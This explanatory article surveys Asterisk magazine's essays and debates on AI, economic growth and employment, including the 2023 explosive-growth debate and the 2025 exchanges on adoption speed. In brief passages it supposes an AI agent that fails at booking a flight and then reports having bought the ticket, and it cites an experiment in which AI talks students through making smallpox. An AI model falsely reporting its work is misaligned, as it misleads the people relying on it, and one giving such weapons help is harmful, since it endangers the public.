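# Asterisk Magazine on AI, economic growth and jobs

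## The magazine and its approach to AI and the economy

*Asterisk* is a nonprofit magazine of long essays, interviews and debates, with roots in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk* (November 21, 2022), editor in chief Clara Collier introduced it as a quarterly journal about "things that matter". Since June 2023, the magazine has published a series of pieces on whether advanced artificial intelligence would speed up economic growth, how fast firms and people would adopt it, and how it would affect jobs.

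On Asterisk's *About* page, the editors promise four themed print issues a year, plus a blog called Dagger for shorter pieces. They have roughly kept to that pace, publishing fifteen issues in a little over three and a half years. Issue 15, on work, came out in 2026. Angela Chen is managing editor, Nadia Asparouhova is publisher, and the company behind the magazine is a registered nonprofit called Obelus, Inc. An obelus is a dagger sign, which, like the asterisk, marks a footnote. Collier chose the magazine's name partly because of a fondness for footnotes. Asterisk's *Write for us! Now accepting pitches for Issue 16* (2026) gives the average essay length as 3,000 to 5,000 words.

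The magazine grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its first fiscal sponsor, and Collier announced the first issue on the movement's online forum. Many people in the movement took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously well before most economists did, and the magazine's choice of subjects reflects this.

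### Who pays for it

Asterisk gets its money from donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Two of its main contributors on AI and the economy worked for the grantmaker when they wrote for the magazine: Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace and risks of AI. The editors say they have full editorial independence and disclose their relationship with funders in any story that may mention those funders.

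They give neither the size of the grant nor its date, so it is hard to check that promise against the older pieces. In June 2023, Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection?* whether AI would make growth explosive. Besiroglu was then associate director of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. An author note states Clancy's position at Open Philanthropy, and the introduction has the usual disclaimer that their opinions are not their employers', but the piece has no note about funding. If Open Philanthropy already supported the magazine then, the current policy would have called for one.

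The two employees of Open Philanthropy, the funder, took different sides. Clancy thought explosive growth unlikely, while Cotra expected faster change than the person arguing with her did. The funder therefore probably didn't buy a point of view in any simple sense, but it is harder to rule out that it influenced which questions seemed worth a long debate. Its researchers had spent years on the possibility of an AI-driven growth explosion, and Besiroglu's footnotes rely on reports by two of them, Cotra and Tom Davidson.

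### Growth, tasks and diffusion

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per capita, which is GDP divided by population, is the standard rough measure of average income. Economists adjust for inflation before comparing years. Because GDP per capita is an average, it can rise while many people's pay doesn't, so readers can infer very little about jobs from a growth forecast.

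In the United States, GDP per capita has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. Clancy and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as a rate at least ten times that of the past century, sustained for at least ten years. Because growth compounds, income doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and in just under four at 20%. After ten years, an average income of $50,000 would grow to about $61,000 at the lower rate and about $310,000 at the higher one. Clancy says a decade at 20% would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the old pace (the exact figure is 92). At the end of the debate, Clancy proposes that the two meet again once GDP per capita has tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% and six at 20%.

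Compounding also explains how forecasts can differ so much. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, an extra 0.1 points would make people about 1% richer after ten years than they would have been, while an extra 30 points would make them about thirteen times as rich.

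A job is a bundle of tasks. A software developer writes code, but also reviews other people's code, sits in meetings and works out what a customer wants. Automation means that a machine takes over a task from a person, and a job disappears only if too few tasks remain. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, part of a 2026 interview series, the writer recalls James Manyika of Google explaining why a task is much easier to automate than a job. Clancy gives older examples in the 2023 debate. Machines took over much of the work of unloading ships, and electronic computers replaced the people who once did calculations by hand. Those workers moved to other tasks, and the rate of economic growth did not change. "Full automation" is the point at which machines can do every task that production and invention require.

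After a machine is invented, getting people to use it can take a long time. Economists call this process diffusion, and one of the magazine's own essays gives a good example. In *Rust and Boll*, Matthews tells the story of John and Mack Rust, brothers who built a mechanical cotton picker. In a 1931 test it picked a bale in a day, which took a typical laborer fifteen days. (Matthews credits the 1931 machine with 75 times a laborer's speed, but that number fits the test two years later, when it picked five bales in a day.) Mass production began only in 1949, at a rival firm, International Harvester. People still picked the entire Louisiana crop by hand in 1948, but by 1972 the hand-picked share was below 0.05%.

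Eighteen years passed between a working demonstration and mass production, and another twenty-three before hand picking had almost disappeared. Part of the delay was due to engineering, since the Rusts went broke before they got a durable model into production. Steel was also scarce during the war. Wages mattered too. International Harvester's analysts estimated that a machine paid for itself once hand picking cost more than about $2.50 per hundred pounds. Mississippi planters paid 57 cents in 1940 and $2.80 in 1948, so even a perfect machine would have been a poor purchase in 1940. People who argue that AI will spread more slowly than its abilities improve have this kind of obstacle in mind.

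### What the magazine has published

An interest in growth was there from the start: the first issue of Asterisk already had an essay on why some countries become rich while others stay poor. AI came into it with Issue 3. The cover of Asterisk's *03* lists twelve pieces, most of them on safety, regulation and forecasting, and only a couple on the economy. The main pieces on growth, adoption and jobs since then, in order of date, are these:

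- **June 2023, Issue 3 (AI).** Clancy and Besiroglu debate explosive growth. Jonathan Mann, in *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, forecasts what language models will do to software employment by 2025. Jeffrey Ding argues that observers overestimate China's AI capabilities.
- **2025.** Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue over how quickly AI will change the world outside the laboratory.
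- **Autumn 2025.** In an issue of Asterisk mostly about institutions and religion, Oliver Kim questions how far anyone can trust long-run GDP estimates.
- **October 2025.** A panel discusses how to share out the wealth that AI might create. Reletter's *Asterisk Magazine* page, part of a directory of newsletters, gives the date as October 20 and the co-hosts as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and Swissnex, a Swiss science network.
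- **November 2025.** The teams behind two rival accounts of AI's future, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, publish a joint essay on what they agree about.
- **Around the end of 2025, Issue 12 (Books).** Karthik Tadepalli argues in Asterisk that growth has slowed because economies are bad at bringing good ideas to market, and that the ideas themselves have not run out.
- **Early 2026, Issue 13 (Science).** Abhishaike Mahajan writes in Asterisk that AI could help drug development most by improving clinical trials, and Andrew Miller compares two approaches to driverless cars.
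- **2026, Issue 15 (Work).** Zilan Qian writes on Chinese attitudes to AI, David Oks on India's IT workers, Anton Leicht on countries behind the technological frontier, Jesse Smith on the building trades, Dylan Matthews on the cotton picker, Kevin Munger on universities, and Collier in defense of paid work. Qian (2026), in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, appeared online on May 20 as a preview of the issue.

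Kim's and Tadepalli's essays bear on the debate over AI, though neither is mainly about it. If historical GDP figures are as unreliable as Kim thinks, so is the long record of past accelerations that Besiroglu uses as evidence that growth can jump again. If Tadepalli is right that the problem is getting ideas to market, a large supply of AI-generated ideas would help less than the growth models imply.

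In 2025 the magazine also tried to find new writers on these subjects by advertising a blogging fellowship, with about fifteen places, meant to improve public discussion of AI. Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows* page records more than 900 applications. The first group's subjects included development economics.

### Ways of staging an argument

The editors have presented these disputes to general readers in several forms. The 2023 debate reads like a chat, but Clancy explains in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that the two men argued "in slow motion", writing in a shared document over a few months. They then recorded a podcast in which each performed his own lines, and talked for another 40 minutes at the end. Writing gave them time to look things up and add footnotes. Each also gave a probability of explosive growth, so readers can see how far apart they were. The weakness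 is that they had no moderator to return to points that one of them dropped.

Mann's piece is a forecast with its reasoning laid out. This is the riskiest form for a writer and probably the most useful for readers, who can check the forecast once its date has passed. The joint essay of November 2025 is nearly the opposite, because the rivals who signed it could include only what they all accepted. Readers learn a lot from it about where the signatories agree, but less about which of them is right.

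Matthews's essay has the advantage of drawing on a historical case whose outcome is known. AI may not be similar enough to the cotton picker for the same lessons to apply, and Matthews admits that some readers will reject the comparison outright. Issue 15 also has reporting on single occupations by people who know them well. Smith has spent 30 years in construction, and Abi Olvera, who writes about on-the-ground knowledge, was a Foreign Service officer for a decade.

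### From models to particular jobs

On Asterisk's *About* page, the editors cite the 2023 debate on "whether AI will lead to economic growth" as a typical piece, alongside a personal essay on Bay Area cults and an agenda for African cities. That description is slightly inaccurate, because even Clancy, the skeptic, thought it very likely that AI would raise growth. The two men disagreed about whether growth would rise tenfold and stay there.

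By 2026 the editors had moved away from that kind of question. In their letter introducing Issue 15, *All Work and No Play* (2026), Collier and Chen joke that economists foresee either new jobs in unimaginable fields or the end of human labor, depending on their modeling assumptions. "We'll leave the economic models to the experts," they write, and turn to specific jobs in specific places. About half of the thirteen essays they describe deal with AI directly. The others cover subjects from pastors' wives to the system that lets countries like Zambia approve life-saving drugs within days.

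The joke is fair, because results in this field do depend heavily on assumptions. Clancy had warned in 2023 that growth models were not suited to forecasting so far outside historical experience. Clancy also thought that the obstacles to automation would be numerous, small and hard for outsiders to see, which is a decent reason to ask a builder about construction. But while Smith can explain why a particular task on a building site is hard to automate, no collection of such accounts can produce an estimate of growth or total employment, so a reader who wants one still needs the models.

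For Issue 16, planned for fall 2026 on the theme of flourishing, the editors asked for essays on how people would find meaning if AI became better than them at everything, a topic even further from economics.

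## Would advanced AI make growth explosive? The 2023 debate

Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would become explosive (about 20% a year or more) if someone built an AI that could do "most or all" of the tasks people do now, including running companies, designing experiments and directing films. Besiroglu thought there was about an 80% chance that someone would build such a system this century, and a 65% chance of explosive growth if they did. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth, given such a system, at 10 to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling", and thought any explosion would probably fall at the low end of the definition.

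By the end, Besiroglu was recommending a probability between 25% and 75%. The bottom of that range is only five points above the top of Clancy's. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the words "most or all". Both men accepted that growth could take off if machines did every task, but they disagreed about what would happen if machines did only most of them, and about how long the rest would still need people.

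### Why AI workers might be different

Besiroglu's case starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea without using it up, a property the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory. Giving a hundred people a computer each means building a hundred computers, but they can all use the same chain rule from calculus. Suppose an economy doubles its workers and its capital, meaning its machines, buildings and tools. It can copy every factory and office it has, so output should double. But it also has twice as many researchers, and everyone can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

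On this account, for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when people in rich countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Since then, growth has depended on how fast the number of researchers rises, because ideas get harder to find. This is the semi-endogenous growth model. Electricity and computers fit it well enough because they made people more productive without adding to the number of workers and inventors, so growth stayed near 2%. AI would add to that number, and investors could get more AI workers by buying more chips.

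Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) later wrote the argument as an equation in *Explosive growth from AI automation*: Y = A × K^β. Y is output, A is productivity (the stock of useful ideas), and K is everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. For ideas, they use an existing estimate of 0.32, based on US data, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. With β at 1, doubling all the inputs multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth accelerates whenever β plus 0.32 exceeds 1, so β could fall to 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating.

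Returns may be even better in software. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu describes a study of the chess program Stockfish, in which doubling the growth of research effort almost doubled the rate of improvement. Chess programs are easier to study than most of the economy because volunteers test every proposed change by playing thousands of games.

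Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In their model, a country that saves 20% of its income grows by 30% a year as long as the hardware for one human-equivalent worker costs no more than about $15,000. Their best guess at the cost is also about $15,000, which leaves little margin for error, and it rests on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does. They concede that an estimate ten times higher would make explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices, although they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper. Their cost figure also leaves out robots.

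### Clancy's assembly line

Clancy answered with a different model, adapted from work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In it, keeping growth at 2% a year requires inventors to complete an enormous number of different tasks, all of them essential. Invention gets harder, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year. The people who did those tasks retrain and move to the others, which gives each remaining task about 1% more labor. This is just enough to cover the extra hours, so growth stays at 2%.

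In this model, invention works like an assembly line. If machines took over half the tasks and the displaced workers sat idle, invention would go no faster, because the other half would take as long as before. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, invention would take half the time. Growth can explode if automation speeds up a great deal, or if it reaches 100% and human work no longer limits the pace of invention.

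For growth to stay steady, each year machines have to take over 1% of the tasks that people *still do*. After a century at that pace, people would be doing about 37% of the original list. If machines took over 1% of the original list every year instead, they would free 2% of the workforce a year once half the list was gone, and 10% a year once nine-tenths was. Growth would speed up long before the list ran out. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasize that the last tasks to go are the most valuable ones, so even a constant pace of automation gives slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end. Clancy's model matches the twentieth century, but only by assuming that machines take over fewer and fewer of the original tasks each year.

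### How much could partial automation add?

Besiroglu's main reply was that growth could explode without full automation. Even if 25% of tasks could never be automated, automating the rest might raise output by "one or two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times). If that increase took a few decades, growth would be explosive during that time. The magazine didn't include the calculation behind this claim, which is short.

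It depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another in production. Call it s. At zero, tasks are like cars and steering wheels, and a warehouse full of spare wheels is no use without more cars. The closer s gets to 1, the better a glut of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines do a share a of all tasks, free and in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Output can then rise at most by a factor of

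(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − s)).

This is a rearrangement of a formula in Erdil and Besiroglu. With s below 1, it gives these ceilings:

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0 | s = 1/3 | s = 1/2 | s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out capital, new ideas and the cost of running the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the US labor force.

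With 75% of tasks automated, Besiroglu's figure of a 10- to 100-fold rise in income is right for elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7. Whether that rise is explosive depends on its speed. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by about six, so a fourfold rise is too small however quickly it comes. An eightfold rise means growth of 23% a year if it takes ten years, but only 7% if it takes thirty. To average 20% a year, a sixteenfold rise has to arrive within about 15 years, and a 64-fold rise within about 23. A transition that takes "decades" is therefore too slow in most of these cases, and Besiroglu's claim holds only with a high elasticity or a quick transition.

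Economists don't agree on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. (Charles "Chad" Jones also helped develop the model Clancy used.) The two measures differ because firms can hand a task from people to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves. The published range may therefore make Besiroglu's case look stronger than it is.

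Jones and Tonetti also calculate the gain if nobody changes jobs. If machines did all the cognitive work now worth a third of GDP, in unlimited quantities, output would rise by just under a fifth. Under the formula above, with all the freed resources moving to other work, the gain would be about 78%. Most of the difference comes from workers retraining, which takes time.

### A billion little bottlenecks

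Clancy's best evidence against large gains from partial automation was that earlier automation hadn't produced them, even though machines had taken over dock work and arithmetic. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines did small pieces of work and firms had to rearrange everything around them, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He added that companies can expand computing power much faster than they can train engineers.

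To show how much faster, Besiroglu said that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, a rise of "roughly 100-million-fold". But that is twenty doublings, or about a million-fold rise. A 100-million-fold rise in ten years would require doubling about every four and a half months. Clancy repeated the larger number while pointing out that the extra computing hadn't raised growth yet. The error doesn't make the argument wrong, since a million-fold rise is still large.

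Clancy then predicted "a billion little bottlenecks", steps that limit the whole process because nobody can speed them up. Clancy's examples are the liveliest part of the debate, though Besiroglu didn't answer all of them.

**Physical work.** Most jobs involve some physical work, and Clancy didn't assume that good robots would be available to do it. Besiroglu expected physical work to become relatively expensive once thinking was cheap, which would lead investors to fund its automation. Clancy agreed about the incentive but noted that rising wages had provided the same incentive for a century without growth speeding up.

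Much of what workers know isn't recorded as data, so a robot might have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice. Besiroglu answered only with the general point that extra computing makes models good at many things. A better answer, from Erdil and Besiroglu's review, is that developers can train one system and copy it everywhere, so even if the first system learned slowly, the copies wouldn't have to repeat the training.

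Some research has to wait for crops to grow or diseases to progress. Besiroglu imagined a thousand times more research effort, with engineers launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, blowing it up and starting again. Better experimental design and simulation would save more time. This is persuasive for rockets but less so for a slow disease, where a hundred parallel trials take as long as one.

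Besiroglu's growth model has the same difficulty. On an Epoch AI podcast, the economist Phil Trammell points out that the standard model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. More engineers will improve a factory faster, but there's a limit to what any number of them can do in five minutes. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell concludes that automated research would still probably produce a technological explosion, though these limits could delay it. Trammell also thinks the standard model could be wrong in the other direction, because large AI systems might coordinate better than teams of people.

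**Human presence.** People pay to see live concerts, often prefer a teacher in the room, and may insist on human judges. Besiroglu didn't address this point in the debate, but the review does. If people insisted on humans for 5 to 10% of tasks, and the elasticity was 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. At 25% and an elasticity of a third, output could rise at most eightfold, as the table shows, and whether growth was explosive would again depend on how fast that rise happened.

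Clancy argued that regulation could slow growth, and listed drug trials, planning permission, professional licenses and the laws that make Americans buy cars through dealers. Besiroglu answered that training costs were falling by about 60% a year, so hobbyists would be able to afford the largest training runs of 2023 within ten years, and enforcing a ban would take extraordinary surveillance. Besiroglu also thought the money at stake would push governments to loosen their rules. Falling training costs would make a ban on building AI harder to enforce, but they do little about rules on using it, because even a cheap AI doctor would need a license.

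In zero-sum competition, rival advertisers, political parties and patent lawyers could all use AI against each other and end up where they started. Besiroglu never replied to this argument.

Clancy doubted that any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but thought that several together could. Sectors without bottlenecks might grow quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up little of GDP. His point about combined bottlenecks also applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's review, which considers nine reasons why growth might not explode and rates five of them "unlikely" to prevent it and four "very unlikely". Five independent obstacles, each with a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, would together block it more often than not. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the obstacles aren't independent, since an AI clever enough to get around one would probably get around others.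 They use a stricter threshold for explosive growth, 30% growth in world output, and consider it "about as likely as not" given AI that can do nearly everything. They call odds below 20% unreasonably low, which rules out nearly all of Clancy's range.

### After the debate

Clancy and Besiroglu talked for another forty minutes on Clancy's podcast, New Things Under the Sun, about policy, "spooky smart AI" and how their own views had changed. Besiroglu's views later changed further. By 2025 Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, which gives them a commercial interest in the question. They told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, that they still expected explosive growth, but not soon. Erdil guessed that an AI able to do every task a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed somewhat earlier.

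Computing power was part of the reason. In 2023 Besiroglu had relied on its growth to carry automation from 20% of tasks to 90% within a few decades. In 2025 Besiroglu estimated that each major new ability had taken about a thousandfold increase in training computation, and that the world could afford only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold. That might be enough for one more such ability, unless methods improved. Besiroglu also dismissed the phrase "intelligence explosion", comparing it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion" when changes in farming, transport, law and finance had mattered too. Erdil said that the world was too rich in detail for abstract reasoning to get very far. Clancy had ended the 2023 debate with a similar point, but Erdil drew the opposite conclusion from it, because a larger economy could run more experiments and collect more data.

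New models have widened the range of answers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop to Besiroglu's. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation moves fast enough, so the outcome again depends on speed.

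Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who wrote that paper, defends it in *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026) against a much lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs that AI affects by the share of their tasks it can do and by the saving on each task, and got an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. Korinek considers this a reasonable description of the AI of 2024, but the estimate does not account for AI improving or helping to improve itself.

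Jones and Tonetti's projections are much closer to Clancy's view. If machines keep improving and spreading as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. But growth starts at 4.2% in that scenario, about twice the usual rate, so the scenario already didn't match actual growth before the paper came out. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post about the paper, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the paper's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then.

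The slowness comes from what Jones calls weak links. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces for Stanford's business school, Jones says that a modern computer has 100 million times as many transistors as a chip from the 1970s, and that this has made Jones perhaps twice as productive. The computer inverts matrices instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these links.

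The historical half of the work is less certain than its precise results suggest. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

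### Forecasts and figures in 2026

Most forecasters expect much slower growth than either side of the 2023 debate was discussing. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the median respondent in every group expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Unlike Clancy and Besiroglu, the respondents weren't assuming AI that can do every task, so someone could forecast 2.5% and still agree with Besiroglu about what such an AI would do.

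The measured effects so far are smaller still, and they come mostly from spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Besiroglu was right that money would pour into computing, but Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but roughly three-quarters of that increase went on imports, which GDP leaves out. Rising share prices during the boom also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

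Both figures are one-off increases in the size of the economy, and neither includes any gain in productivity, the subject of the 2023 debate. Furman sees some signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

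This does little to support Clancy's position, because the debate was about AI that could do most or all human work. Even a correct model might not help for a long time, because in Jones and Tonetti's simulations based on American business, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether it later explodes or fades away.

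## How fast could AI change the economy? The 2025 exchanges

It may take decades of growth figures to tell which economic model is right, so the magazine's next AI debaters looked for evidence that could arrive within a year or two. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed how long AI would take to change the world outside the companies that build it. Narayanan, who teaches at Princeton, had just written *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor. The essay argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

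### Learning from real mistakes

Narayanan argues that the outside world puts a "speed limit" on AI development. Suppose a company wants to build an agent, an AI system that can act as well as answer questions, to book business trips. The agent will mishandle some canceled flights and changes of plan. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to deal with such cases, but that much of the learning has to happen while it does real work inside organizations. That takes time, and few customers want to put up with a system's mistakes while it learns.

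An agent's usefulness also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Narayanan found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online, because a reader can skip a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money.

Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn mostly from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy to get. In her made-up example, ten million rounds of video games might teach a system so much that it needed only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Needing a thousand times less real-world data would remove most of the speed limit. Narayanan agreed that skills transferring this well would count heavily against the idea. Neither knew of a good way to test for this. Outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't easily tell whether a model has learned to do something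 new or had already seen it in training.

Cotra was also worried because she thought the companies were putting just enough work into products to keep investors interested while they aimed for a fully general system. They might use AI almost entirely to speed up research on AI and chips, and put off building a good personal assistant because it would be much easier later. The rest of the economy would then change little for a while, and then a great deal all at once. Narayanan thought this was unlikely, again because so much learning has to come from use. He said companies had already had to put more effort into products than they'd hoped.

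### Capability and reliability

Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what an AI system can do at its best and what it does dependably. If booking a trip takes 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get the whole booking right only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 95% of the time. If each such improvement takes another long round of real-world use, useful agents will arrive slowly.

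Cotra doubted that reliability was a separate problem. She thought AI was already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. In the travel example, an agent that caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors would raise its success rate from 60% to 95% without getting better at the individual steps. Progress in one or two general skills could therefore make agents dependable at many jobs at once. Narayanan accepted that the gap might close quickly, but he thought it would more likely take a long time, and he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would close it.

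### The last job and the first disaster

Partway through their exchange, Cotra noticed that they were answering different questions. Narayanan was mostly thinking about how long AI would take to replace people in every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, where regulation and caution delay adoption. Cotra was asking when the first drastic consequence would appear anywhere, which depends on the fastest users, including criminals, who ignore licensing rules.

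Cotra's example was an experiment in which AI successfully talks high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the supply of materials than stop AI development, but said that strong enough evidence could justify "some version of a pause", provided that freely available models weren't just as good. A forecast of slow economic growth doesn't rule out this kind of harm, because the many small bottlenecks Clancy describes could hold down average growth for decades and do very little to stop one reckless user.

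Narayanan and Cotra were closer on what the economy would eventually look like. Narayanan expected that running a company without AI would become as absurd as running one without the internet. Cotra described chief executives who are in charge "on paper" but must let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. Narayanan thought the economy was heading that way too, but over decades, with people's jobs shifting toward whatever AI couldn't yet do. Cotra thought there was a good chance the change would take only a few years.

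### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan said an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because costs tend to fall. He said the same of a practical skill that a company had developed almost entirely in the lab, such as drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also shift his view substantially if a look inside AI companies showed that they trusted AI to lead teams, choose suppliers and move large sums of money.

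The clearest test came from Cotra, who asked Narayanan about a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be a "big shift". When GPT-4 came out in 2023, many people expected such agents almost immediately, but half a dozen obstacles turned up. Cotra set no equally definite test for her own view, although slow progress in transferring skills would count against it.

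The test depends partly on Narayanan's own taste, so his current views are relevant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still argue Narayanan's main point, that changes in people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

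The essay also shifts the emphasis to adoption. In 2025 Narayanan was defending a limit on how fast AI could *develop*, as well as on how fast people would adopt it. With AI's abilities improving this quickly, his case has to rest mostly on slow adoption.

### What the rivals agreed on

Seven months after the dialogue, Narayanan and Kapoor signed an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. These three had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future but found none.

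The signatories define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can just as well, faster and more cheaply. They expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Firms will gradually hand tasks to AI as they come to trust it, and people who lose one task will probably move to another, as in Clancy's model. Research will speed up, though not dramatically, because some other step will hold it back. The signatories agree that things will not be normal at all if companies build and deploy strong AGI in the next decade.

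Much of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI. If AI could do virtually everything faster and more cheaply, displaced workers would have almost nowhere to go, so the economy could hardly carry on as before. Until strong AGI exists, people must still be better or cheaper at something, but the definition doesn't guarantee that there will be enough of that work or that the people who need it can do it. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Clancy and Besiroglu had argued about a similar question, which was how much changes when machines can do most tasks but not all.

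The two sides disagree sharply about whether strong AGI is coming soon. The median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a lab, because it would need feedback from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They concede that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within ten years.

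Several of the shared forecasts are so cautious that they could hardly turn out wrong. The signatories think it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat human experts on every task in the benchmarks that companies used to present their models in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. It might do well on average but occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on the airline's website and then reporting that it had bought the ticket.

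They also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. American incomes kept growing at about 2% a year while the internet spread, so this view is compatible with everything from ordinary growth to the explosive growth Besiroglu describes.

### The forecasts a year later

All the signatories expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That forecast looks weakest in mathematics, where Narayanan's speed limit applies least because a computer can check a proof, which lets a model practice without a customer or a laboratory. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI can learn to manage a business trip without practicing on real travelers.

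The forecast about benchmarks looks sound so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks came largely from two existing benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The *AI 2027* team consider these benchmarks important evidence about the automation of AI research. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time.

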